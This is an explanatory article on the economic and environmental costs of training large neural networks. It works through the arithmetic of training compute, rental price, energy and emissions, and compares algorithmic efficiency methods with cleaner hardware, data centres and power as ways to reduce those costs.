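# Compute-efficient deep learning as a response to the economic and environmental costs of training large models

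## How the cost of a training run is calculated

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program finds these numbers by running examples through the network and correcting them a little each time, over many thousands of rounds. Compute-efficient deep learning is the field that tries to train a network of a given quality with less computation.

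Compute-efficient deep learning has become urgent because, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022), a survey of more than 200 papers, calls the economic and environmental costs unsustainable and argues that further progress demands training methods that need less computation. Some people who worry about these costs would instead put the effort into efficient chips and clean power, others into public computers that researchers share, or into open models that spare people from training their own. Comparing these remedies requires knowing what makes up the cost of a training run, starting with a single training step.

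### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch, a small portion of the training data. For text, the data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer loads the batch from storage into main memory, and its CPU, the general-purpose processor, prepares it. The batch then moves to a GPU, the type of chip used to train most neural networks.

In the forward pass, the chip feeds the batch through the network layer by layer to produce a prediction (in a language model, a prediction of the next token). A formula then turns the error of that prediction into a single number, the loss. The chip stores the intermediate results because the backward pass needs them. In the backward pass, the chip works from the loss back towards the first layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall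 if that parameter changed slightly. Finally, a part of the program called the optimiser updates all the parameters using the gradients, a step size and its own records of earlier steps. The process then repeats with the next batch.

Bartoldson and colleagues write the total training time as a sum over these iterations:

T_total = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Training time is the number of iterations times the time per iteration, if every iteration takes about equally long. Consider a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text, which is small by current standards. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, mostly used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens per iteration. At that batch size, training the model takes about 38,000 iterations. The time per iteration depends on how much arithmetic it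 requires and how fast the chip performs it.

### Where the factor of six comes from

The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a language model the total follows a short rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues used the rule in 2020, counting all parameters except those in the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

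Nearly all the work in such a model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, and each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2 FLOP. The other 4 come from the backward pass. Suppose the layer computes Y = XW, where X is the input and W the matrix of parameters. The chip already has the gradient of the loss L with respect to Y, from the layer above, and has to work out two more:

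dL/dW = Xᵀ · dL/dY

dL/dX = dL/dY · Wᵀ

For each layer, the backward pass computes two matrix products. The first gives the gradient for the layer's own parameters, and the second is passed to the layer below, which needs it for the same calculation. Each product is the same size as the one in the forward pass, so each takes another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, as derived in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model. The first layer doesn't need the second product because there is no layer below it, so Epoch AI gives its ratio of backward to forward work as 1:1, compared with 2:1 for every other layer. In a deep network, this hardly changes the total.

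The rule omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, whatever the number of parameters. Almost all current language models are transformers, which make these comparisons in an operation called attention, through which each token draws on the tokens before it. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of this extra work to the rest as the text length divided by eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For a model about 8,000 wide, the extra work exceeds the rest only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. A small model 2,048 wide that reads 2,048 tokens at a time needs an eighth more computation. Since a token attends only to earlier ones, good code can skip half of the comparisons, and *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight coding model, includes this saving in its formula for training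 computation. The rule is therefore accurate to within ten or fifteen per cent for ordinary text lengths but poor for very long ones.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the rule should therefore count only the parameters that each token passes through, which can be a small fraction of the model's total.

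### From FLOP to dollars, energy and carbon

The small model needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The chip time this takes depends on the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. This example uses NVIDIA's H100 because so many people rent it. The University of Tübingen, in its specifications for users of its machine-learning cloud, lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. That figure applies only with sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the matrices. The correct peak for a dense model is half that, about 989 trillion FLOP per second.

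No training run reaches its chips' peak speed. Chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and some operations are slow for reasons that a FLOP count doesn't capture. Bartoldson and colleagues timed an image-recognition network on an A100, the H100's predecessor. Splitting the network's large matrices into smaller factors made it slower, even though this cut the number of FLOP significantly. Removing its normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate results, made it much faster but barely changed the FLOP count, because those layers do little arithmetic but move a lot of data.

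Memory limits also make training slower. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a large model trained with 4 million tokens per batch. Storing every intermediate result would take 84 terabytes, more than a thousand H100s can hold. Programs therefore discard some of these results and compute them again during the backward pass. The rule of six excludes this repeated work, so it appears in this calculation as lower utilisation, assumed here to be 40%.

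An H100 running at 40% of 989 trillion FLOP per second completes about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The small run therefore takes 84 GPU-hours, which is three and a half days on one chip at eight seconds per iteration, or half a day on an eight-chip server. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, writes the same relation as an equation: 6 × parameters × tokens = combined actual speed of the chips × training time.

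The hourly price of renting a GPU varies by measure and over time. The calculation below uses $2.95 per GPU-hour, the H100 price for 28 November 2026 given in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices can also rise as a chip ages. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 because demand outran supply.

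Electricity use per GPU-hour is the chip's power multiplied by an overhead factor. The H100 draws up to 700 watts. An assumed overhead factor of 1.5 covers the rest of the server, the network, cooling and losses in power delivery, which brings the total to 1.05 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour. Emissions depend on the grid's carbon intensity, which is the greenhouse gas released per unit of electricity, expressed in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). The assumed intensity is 0.4 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, a mid-range value for a grid that still burns a lot of fossil fuel.

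The second run in the table uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which is frontier scale. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that would train a dense model with about 910 billion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens.

| Step | Assumption | Small run | Frontier-scale run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × parameters × tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chip time | 989 trillion FLOP/s at 40% utilisation | 84 GPU-hours | 70 million GPU-hours |
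| Rent | $2.95 per GPU-hour | $249 | $207 million |
| Electricity | 700 W × 1.5 | 88 kWh | 74 million kWh |
| Emissions | 0.4 kg CO2e per kWh | 35 kg | 29,500 tonnes |

The larger run is about 830,000 times the smaller in every row because each conversion multiplies by a constant. A student could pay for the smaller run out of pocket. The larger run would use 100,000 H100s for 29 days and draw about 105 megawatts throughout.

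The dollar figure is the least reliable guide to what a developer pays for the frontier-scale run, because nobody rents 100,000 chips at an hourly market rate and the largest developers often own theirs. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that estimates for frontier runs based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on the depreciation of owned hardware plus its energy. On that basis, the $207 million would be nearer $100 million. Rent already includes electricity, so adding the rent and power rows would count it twice. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, power makes up about eight cents of the $2.95.

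The price of a training run and its carbon emissions therefore depend on partly different factors. Moving the frontier-scale run from the assumed grid to one that emits 0.05 kilograms per kilowatt-hour would cut its emissions from 29,500 tonnes to 3,700 but barely change its price. Utilisation affects both, because the run needs 94 million GPU-hours at 30% utilisation but only 56 million at 50%.

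The table covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It leaves out experiments, failed runs, salaries and the emissions from manufacturing the chips. It also doesn't include AI companies' actual spending or measurements of electricity use from power meters.

### Better hardware, better code, better algorithms

Each factor in the calculation offers a way to save. Better hardware raises the peak speed per dollar or per watt. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which halves the price of a run of fixed size in about 1.7 years. But the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, so their cost still more than triples annually (5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4), which is roughly the rate Epoch AI reports. A newer chip also saves a renter money only if its speed has risen by more than its price. According to EconoTimes,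 the B200, from NVIDIA's next generation, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November 2026, so it had to do more than three times the work of an H100 to be cheaper.

Better low-level code runs the same training computation faster on the same chip. Flash Attention is the standard example. A naive program writes the full table of comparisons between tokens to main memory and then reads it back, and for long texts this table is enormous. Flash Attention processes the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast local memory, and keeps running totals so that the blocks combine into the exact result. The number of FLOP remains quadratic in the length of the text, but far less data moves to and from main memory. In the chain above, this counts as higher utilisation. Going from 40% to 50% would shorten the small run from 84 GPU-hours to 67.

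Changing the training algorithm changes what the program computes. Bartoldson and colleagues sort these changes by whether they affect the model, the data or the optimisation. A researcher might remove an expensive type of layer, skip the backward pass for examples from which the model would learn little more, or switch to an optimiser that needs fewer steps. Most of these changes reduce the number of parameters or tokens in the rule of six. Some save time without saving FLOP, as removing the normalisation layers did, so the survey defines its subject, algorithmic speedup, in terms of training time.

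The three kinds of savings multiply. A year's progress in chips (a factor of 1.49), the utilisation gain just mentioned (1.25) and an algorithm that halves the FLOP (2) would together divide the cost of the run by 3.7, from $249 to about $67. Only the last two, a combined factor of 2.5, are certain to reduce its emissions, because a chip that does more work per dollar does not necessarily do more per watt.

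Algorithmic savings are harder to measure than savings from a new chip or better low-level code. Those changes produce the same model apart from rounding errors, so comparing training times is enough. But a change of algorithm produces a different model, perhaps a worse one, so a fair comparison has to hold quality constant. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's result. If the old method reaches a certain loss with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one reaches it with 4 × 10¹⁹, the compute-equivalent gain is 3.

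Small differences in quality can translate into large gains on this measure. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. A method that lowers the loss by 1% at equal compute is therefore equivalent to using about 22% more compute. The exponent will differ for other models and data, but the curve is flat enough that a slightly undertuned baseline can make a new method look like a substantial algorithmic advance. The gain may also change with the compute budget, so a factor of 3 measured on the 84-hour run may not hold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

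## The case for cheaper training through better algorithms

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues argued in *Green AI* (2019) that researchers should cut the cost of training by changing the algorithm. At the time, the highest price they could quote for training a language model was $250,000. Some language models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Efficiency beside accuracy

Schwartz and colleagues use "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy through massive computation. They define "Green AI" as research that produces new results without increasing computation, and ideally while reducing it. They sampled 60 papers from leading conferences and recorded what each claimed as its main contribution. Accuracy was the main target of 90% of the papers from ACL (a language conference), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). The sample is too small to give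 exact percentages, but the imbalance is large enough to remain even with considerable sampling error.

They describe the cost of a research result R with a simple proportionality:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments with different hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the step size, that a developer chooses before training. For a language model, E × D corresponds to the rule of six. H accounts for the experiments that a calculation for the final training run leaves out. Schwartz and colleagues cite a case in which Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks while searching for a better architecture, so any reduction in E or D would have saved computation on every one of those networks.

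Increasing these factors also brings diminishing returns. The image-recognition network ResNeXt uses almost 35% more computation per image than its predecessor, ResNet, and its accuracy is 0.5% higher.

"Green AI" proposed reporting efficiency alongside accuracy, measured as the number of FLOP needed to produce the result, including the tuning experiments. It favored FLOP because carbon emissions depend on the local grid, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware, so none of the three allows a fair comparison between laboratories. It also called for authors to publish the full curve of accuracy against computing budget, and for reviewers to credit papers that save computation without setting a record. The aim was to let "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" write papers good enough for the best conferences.

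Schwartz and colleagues called Green AI an option, not a mandate, and said that Red AI had contributed a lot. They saw releasing trained models as part of the same programme as better algorithms, because it saves others the cost of training their own.

Their definition has lasted better than their measure. A systematic review with the same main title, *Green AI* (2025), finds that researchers still widely cite it as the basic definition of the term, although many later definitions put more weight on energy and carbon. But Dwyer (2026), in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, reports that the field still has no standard measure of efficiency that combines a model's quality with its size and the computation it uses. He offers one possible formula, which divides a quality score by the number of parameters times the computing throughput, but its flaws show how hard such a measure is to devise. A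 program that made better use of the same chip would score worse, and the formula ignores how long training takes.

### The gap between theory and practice

Schwartz and colleagues argued that researchers should value efficiency more. A year later, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers would soon have to become more efficient, because compute has to grow much faster than performance does. They compared the slowest growth in compute that theory allows with the growth they measured in published papers.

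The theoretical part takes a few steps. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, n. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, and therefore grows at least as n². Statistical theory says that the error of an estimate falls at best as 1/√n. If performance P means one divided by the error, then n has to grow at least as P². Putting these together:

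compute ∝ n² ∝ (P²)² = P⁴

To halve the error, a developer needs four times the data and four times the parameters, which is 16 times the compute.

Thompson and colleagues say that deep learning requires a lot of computation by design, and illustrate this with a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 variables matter. A model with only those 10 variables needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a flexible model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, here a penalty that pushes the coefficients of useless variables towards zero, brought that down to 175. It saved much less computation than data, though, because the program still had to estimate all 1,000 coefficients. Deep learning similarly works without anyone specifying which features matter, but the network must fit a huge number of them as a result.

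"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" collected 1,058 papers and looked for the computation used to produce each result. For ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, it plotted error against computation on logarithmic axes, where a straight line indicates a power law. The line's slope was −0.11, so compute grew as about the ninth power of performance (1/0.11 ≈ 9). At that rate, halving the error takes 512 times the compute, compared with 16 times under a fourth-power relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9.

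For other tasks they had to estimate computation from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. These estimates gave an exponent of 7.7 for answering questions about a text, and about 50 for object detection, machine translation and picking out names in text. An exponent of 50 would mean that halving the error takes 10¹⁵ times the compute. That figure is better read as a sign that extra compute had hardly reduced errors in those areas than as a law to extrapolate from.

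Better algorithms could save a lot of compute because current methods scale with roughly the ninth power of improvement, while the theoretical minimum is the fourth power. Thompson and colleagues projected that cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute on the existing trend. Under the fourth-power law, the same improvement would take only 28 times more (2.3⁴). The projection depends heavily on the exponent, however. It fits the exponent of about 14 that they found for ImageNet with the hardware-based estimate, while an exponent of 9 gives about 1,800 times more compute.

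The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A lower bound rules out any method that needs less compute, but it doesn't show that any method can reach it, and the true minimum for photographs could already be close to the ninth power. The bound also concerns the error of a numerical estimate, whereas ImageNet error is the share of pictures a model labels wrongly. Thompson and colleagues argue that the comparison is reasonable because both average an error over many examples, but they do not claim that the two are always equivalent. The slope also comes from papers by researchers with different aims, most of whom weren't trying to save compute. Computation explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance, leaving more than half to other causes.

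Language models don't clearly follow this pattern either. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, which would be a twentieth-power law in Thompson's terms. But part of that loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no algorithm can remove, so the exponent overstates the room for improvement.

As a robustness check, they added a time trend to the ImageNet data. The trend explained another 12% of the variation and implied that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or slightly more than a doubling each year. They cautioned that the gain might apply mostly to performance behind the cutting edge, and that finding better algorithms might itself take more compute. They also expected researchers to move to other kinds of machine learning if deep learning could not become dramatically more efficient.

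### Five premises and what they need

Bartoldson and colleagues build on both of these papers. They give five reasons why the present cost of training is a problem. They argue that algorithms are the natural place to reduce that cost because current practice far exceeds Thompson's lower bounds and because algorithmic gains compound with gains in hardware and low-level code.

The case for better algorithms is strong because an algorithm that halves chip time also halves the rent, electricity use and emissions. By contrast, clean power lowers only the emissions, and a shared public computer lowers only the price researchers pay. A better algorithm also runs on chips people already own and costs almost nothing to copy. Its savings multiply with those from better chips, so relying on hardware progress is no reason to oppose algorithmic work.

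However, a better chip multiplies the value of an algorithm just as much as the algorithm multiplies the value of the chip, so compounding is a reason to invest in both and doesn't show which should get the next dollar. The gains also fail to compound when an algorithm suits the hardware badly, as with the factorised image network that needed fewer FLOP but ran more slowly. Any case for prioritising algorithms has to rest on the five premises, each of which supports it only under certain conditions.

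According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the compute used for training doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), and roughly every six months in the years that followed. If chips can't keep up with this growth, progress will slow to the pace of chip improvements. Better algorithms can prevent this only if they improve the best results at the largest budgets. A method that reproduces a five-year-old result at a tenth of the cost doesn't improve those results. Thompson and colleagues raised this doubt about their own time trend.

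The survey quotes a cost of $1.65 million to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and about $35 million to repeat the experiments behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. It also cites a projection that the largest training run of 2026 would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year. That projection was too high by a factor of many thousands. High training costs limit progress only when they grow faster than what buyers will pay. A company whose revenue triples every year can afford to have its training costs triple too, but a university department can't afford that growth.

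The environmental argument rests partly on an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that developing one language model could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that later work revised such figures, but still consider the revised footprint too large to ignore. Better algorithms reduce that footprint only if developers do less computation in total. If they use the saved computation to train a larger model, emissions don't fall. The argument also needs a reason to prefer better algorithms to clean electricity, since moving the frontier-scale run in the earlier example to a cleaner grid cut its emissions eightfold without changing the program.

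Some devices are too weak to train a network at all. Bartoldson and colleagues mention ocean sensors and planetary probes, which can run a finished model but depend on a central server to update it. This premise gets less attention than the others, but the alternatives to better algorithms help least here. A probe far from Earth can't readily use a shared supercomputer, and cheap clean power in a data centre doesn't charge its battery. A training method for these devices has to work with very little memory and energy, and many methods that save FLOP use more memory.

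The remaining premise is that training costs exclude poorer researchers. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Ahmed and Wahed's analysis of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, which found a growing gap between large firms and non-elite universities and attributed it to unequal access to computing power, which Ahmed and Wahed call the compute divide. An algorithm that cuts everyone's compute needs tenfold does not narrow this divide, because a company with 100,000 GPUs still has a thousand times as many as a university with 100. Cheaper training helps the university only if some fixed amount of compute is enough for worthwhile research and the saving brings it within reach. The example of the undergraduate with a laptop depends on such a threshold. The methods also have to be public and work on small machines. Dwyer notes that researchers have derived scaling laws on large installations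 and have not tested them enough on constrained hardware.

### What counts as a speedup

Bartoldson and colleagues define an algorithmic speedup with two numbers. The old recipe reaches quality Q in time T, and the new one reaches quality Q′ in time T′. Then:

ε = T / T′

δ = (Q′ − Q) / Q

ε is how many times faster the new recipe is, and δ is the relative change in quality. The new recipe is faster only if ε is above 1.

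Suppose the old recipe takes 84 hours to train a model that answers 60% of a test's questions correctly, and a new recipe takes 56 hours and scores 61.2%. This gives ε = 84/56 = 1.5 and δ = 1.2/60 = +0.02. The new recipe is faster and more accurate, so anyone who uses the same kind of hardware and cares about this test should switch.

Suppose that another recipe takes only 28 hours but scores 57%. Here ε = 3 and δ = −0.05, so the new recipe is faster but scores lower. The definition doesn't determine whether three times the speed is worth losing three percentage points. A more useful comparison is with the time the old recipe would need to reach 57%. If a shortened version of the old recipe reaches that score in 25 hours, the new one is no improvement. If it needs 50 hours, the new recipe is about 1.8 times faster at that quality. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole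 curves of quality against time, and looking for recipes that no other recipe beats on both.

The size of δ also depends on how one expresses quality. A drop in accuracy from 96% to 95% is a δ of about −0.01, but it raises the error rate by a quarter. The compute-equivalent gain avoids this by holding quality fixed, but finding the matching point requires more training runs.

### Five ways to change a training program

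A method can cut the number of training iterations, the time each one takes, or both. Bartoldson and colleagues divide the parts of training that a method can change into function, data and optimisation. The function is the network, with its layers and parameters. The data includes the training examples and everything the program computes from them, such as gradients. Optimisation covers the loss and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. A researcher can apply one of five actions to any of these parts.

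| Action | Example | Part changed | What it mainly cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Selective-Backprop | Data | Time per iteration |
| Restrict | Mixed-precision training | Function | Time per iteration |
| Reorder | Progressive resizing | Data | Time per iteration |
| Replace | AdamW | Optimisation | Number of iterations |
| Retrofit | Switch Transformer | Function | Number of iterations |

Selective-Backprop runs the forward pass on every example, then skips the backward pass for many of those with low loss. The backward pass takes about two thirds of the computation, so skipping it for half the examples saves about a third. On small image datasets, the method trained 3.5 times faster but with lower accuracy. High-loss examples are also sometimes mislabelled rather than informative, and later methods try to filter those out.

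Mixed-precision training stores many of the network's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the data to move for those numbers and lets the chip use its fastest circuits. Very small gradients can round to zero in the shorter format, so some parameters stop updating. To prevent this, the program multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass, which makes all the gradients larger by the same factor. It then converts the gradients to 32 bits and divides them by the same constant before it updates the parameters.

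Progressive resizing trains the network on small versions of the images at first and larger ones later. Halving an image's width and height cuts the computation to about a quarter. If half the iterations use such images, total computation falls to 62.5% of the original, which makes training 1.6 times faster if computation, rather than data loading, limits the speed. Accuracy stays the same or sometimes improves, because the network sees objects at several sizes. Reordering can also apply to the function. PipeTransformer gradually freezes layers that have finished learning, so they need no more gradients or updates, and it reached a speedup of up to 2.83 without losing accuracy.

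AdamW is an optimiser that researchers adopted as a replacement for the earlier optimiser Adam. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, based on that parameter's past gradients. Developers often also want to shrink all parameters slightly at each step to discourage extreme values. Adding a penalty to the loss does this badly in Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest. AdamW instead shrinks the parameters directly. This takes almost no extra time, and the model improves more per iteration, so it needs fewer iterations.

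Retrofitting adds something, which usually makes each iteration slower or leaves its speed unchanged. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model from Google, has up to a trillion parameters. It uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model, but its additional parameters let it learn more from each batch. It trained seven times faster than T5, the ordinary transformer used as its baseline. Its loss also needs an extra term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, because otherwise some of them would get too little training.

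These categories overlap, as Bartoldson and colleagues note. A mixture-of-experts layer can count as a retrofit, because it adds parameters, or as a replacement, because it takes the place of an ordinary layer.

### What large developers use in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a training recipe in unusual detail, and all five actions appear in it. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts layers contain 384 experts that a router chooses between, and each token passes through six of them plus one that all tokens share. As a result, only 49 billion parameters, about 3%, are active for any token. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives

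6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 33 times as much compute for the same text. This ratio overstates the saving, because the dense model would probably be better. The fair comparison is with a dense model of equal quality, which would have between 49 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts layers also serve some of the five premises but work against another. The whole model must sit in memory even though each token uses only 3% of it. Even at half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro would fill ten H100s before the program stored any gradients. An ocean sensor needs a model that uses less memory. The layers also made training unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss. One of DeepSeek's fixes lets the router work with slightly older parameters. It makes training about 20% slower, so the program switches it on only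 after a jump and later returns to normal training.

DeepSeek replaced AdamW with a newer optimiser, Muon, for most of the network. Like many optimisers, Muon keeps a running accumulation of recent gradients, M, for each matrix of parameters. A few directions in M are usually much stronger than the rest, so a plain update mostly moves the parameters along those. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the singular values in Σ give the strength of each direction. Muon evens out the directions by replacing M with an approximation of UVᵀ, in which every direction has strength 1.

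Computing U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon uses only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do best. It first scales M down so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats the step

M → aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each singular value s then becomes a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. DeepSeek uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 for the first eight steps. For a weak direction with s = 0.1, the value rises to 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. Two final steps with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5 settle all the singular values at 1. These steps add computation to every training iteration in the hope that training will need fewer iterations. DeepSeek chose Muon for its faster convergence and greater stability, but its description of the optimiser contains no timed comparison with AdamW. The company kept AdamW for a few parts of the model, including the embedding tables and the final prediction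 layer.

DeepSeek also reorders the data in a way that resembles progressive resizing. Training starts on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and moves to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. In a dense model about 8,000 wide, comparing tokens with one another adds around 6% to the rest of the computation at the starting length, but at a million tokens it would take about 15 times as much computation as everything else. Training mostly on short sequences avoids that extra computation.

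The model avoids full attention even on long sequences. In some layers, it compresses every four tokens into one entry, and each token attends to the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant to it. In others, it compresses every 128 tokens into one entry, and each token attends to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words tend to matter most. DeepSeek emphasises the saving from running the finished model. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed.

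Developers sometimes accept additions that slow each training iteration. DeepSeek widened the connections that carry information between layers, and even after a lot of engineering, this added 6.7% to the time of a pipeline stage, the share of the network that one group of chips handles. If that slowdown applied to the whole run, the change would save time only if it cut the number of iterations by more than about 6.3%.

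Removal is less conspicuous in current recipes, perhaps because earlier researchers already removed much of what was easy to do without. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a model without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), position markers for tokens, or the constant terms that layers usually add to their outputs. Its designers also replaced ordinary layers with mixture-of-experts layers and report better accuracy with a fraction of the active parameters. DeepSeek filters automatically generated and templated pages out of its web data to protect the model's quality, but each deleted token also saves computation unless another replaces it.

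NVIDIA has taken low-precision training furthest. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports training on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a format with four bits per number, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the approach to a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor that keeps them in a useful range. Whether this makes training faster depends on the chip. DeepSeek used four-bit numbers for its experts in the later stages of training to save memory and computation, but its engineers note that existing hardware multiplies a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than it multiplies two eight-bit numbers. They estimate that future chips could do it a third more efficiently.

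## The case for other remedies: cleaner data centres, shared computers and open models

The rival remedies mostly leave the training program alone and change the hardware, the power supply or who has access to the results.

### Four factors in a carbon footprint

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, argue that good engineering and a good choice of site can cut the emissions of training up to a thousandfold. They split the footprint into four factors:

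- the model, meaning how much computation the network needs to reach a given quality
- the machine, meaning the chip that runs it
- the data centre, whose efficiency they measure as total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment
- the location, which determines the carbon intensity of the power

In 2020, cooling and power delivery added an industry average of 58% to the electricity that data centres used for computing, compared with about 10% at large cloud providers.

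Because the factors multiply, moderate savings on each produce a huge saving overall. The paper's main example starts in 2017 with the original transformer, trained on a P100 (an NVIDIA chip designed for graphics) in an average data centre on an average grid. It ends in 2021 with Primer, a modified transformer of the same quality, trained on Google's own TPUv4 chips in Iowa. If the original run used 1,000 kWh, it would have emitted 488 kg of CO2e, at 0.488 kg per kWh.

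| Factor | Typical saving | Saving in the example | Electricity left | Emissions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 to 10 times | 4.2 times | 238 kWh | 116 kg |
| Machine | 2 to 5 times | 13.7 times | 17 kWh | 8.5 kg |
| Data centre | 1.4 to 2 times | 1.4 times | 12 kWh | 5.9 kg |
| Location | 5 to 10 times | about 9 times | 12 kWh | 0.65 kg |

Patterson and colleagues put the total at 83 times less energy and 747 times less CO2e. (The rounded factors give 81 for energy.)

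The model factor is algorithmic speedup, so this is only partly an alternative to better algorithms. Without Primer, the other three factors would still have cut emissions by a factor of about 178, but they would have cut energy use by a factor of 20 instead of 83. Google found Primer through neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. The search used 6.2 MWh. An earlier search used 7.5 MWh and produced the Evolved Transformer, which saved 15 times that much energy when it was used to train a single large model, Meena.

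The example probably overstates the usual gain from better hardware. Its machine factor of 13.7 is far above the typical range because the comparison starts with a chip that wasn't designed for machine learning, and the figure also includes better utilisation and four years of progress in chip manufacturing. The gain between Google's own chips of 2019 and 2021 was 2.4 times.

Two of the factors, the data centre and the grid, also offer limited savings. A data centre can't use less electricity than its computers do, so a provider whose data centre uses 1.10 times as much as its computers can save at most another 9%. A developer who has already moved to a grid that is 93% carbon-free, as Iowa's was for Google in 2020, can't repeat that saving. Chips and algorithms have no such obvious limit, and they offer most of the remaining savings for a company that already trains in an efficient data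 centre on clean power.

The paper's second example compares GPT-3 with GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model that Google trained about 18 months later. GLaM has seven times as many parameters but uses only 8% of them for each token. Training it took 2.8 times less energy, and the electricity in Oklahoma, where it was trained, was about five times cleaner, so emissions fell 14-fold. The location therefore cut emissions more than the new algorithm and chip combined. But GLaM was also the better model, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that training it only to GPT-3's quality would have halved its energy use again. In that case the algorithm and chip would have cut emissions by a factor of 5.6, slightly more than the location did.

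They also disagree with the recommendation in "Green AI" to measure efficiency in FLOP. FLOP counts can be a poor guide to energy use, since fetching data from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. One automated search found networks that ran faster despite using 2.4 times as many FLOP. That fits what Bartoldson and colleagues saw when they removed normalisation layers.

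The two camps largely agree on incentives. An earlier report by the same group, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), asked researchers to publish energy use and CO2e, and asked conferences to reward efficiency as well as accuracy. "Green AI" had asked reviewers for much the same. The camps disagree about how much depends on researchers' restraint. The best argument for relying less on restraint is that chips and data centres get more efficient even if research culture doesn't change, because Google and its competitors pay for the electricity.

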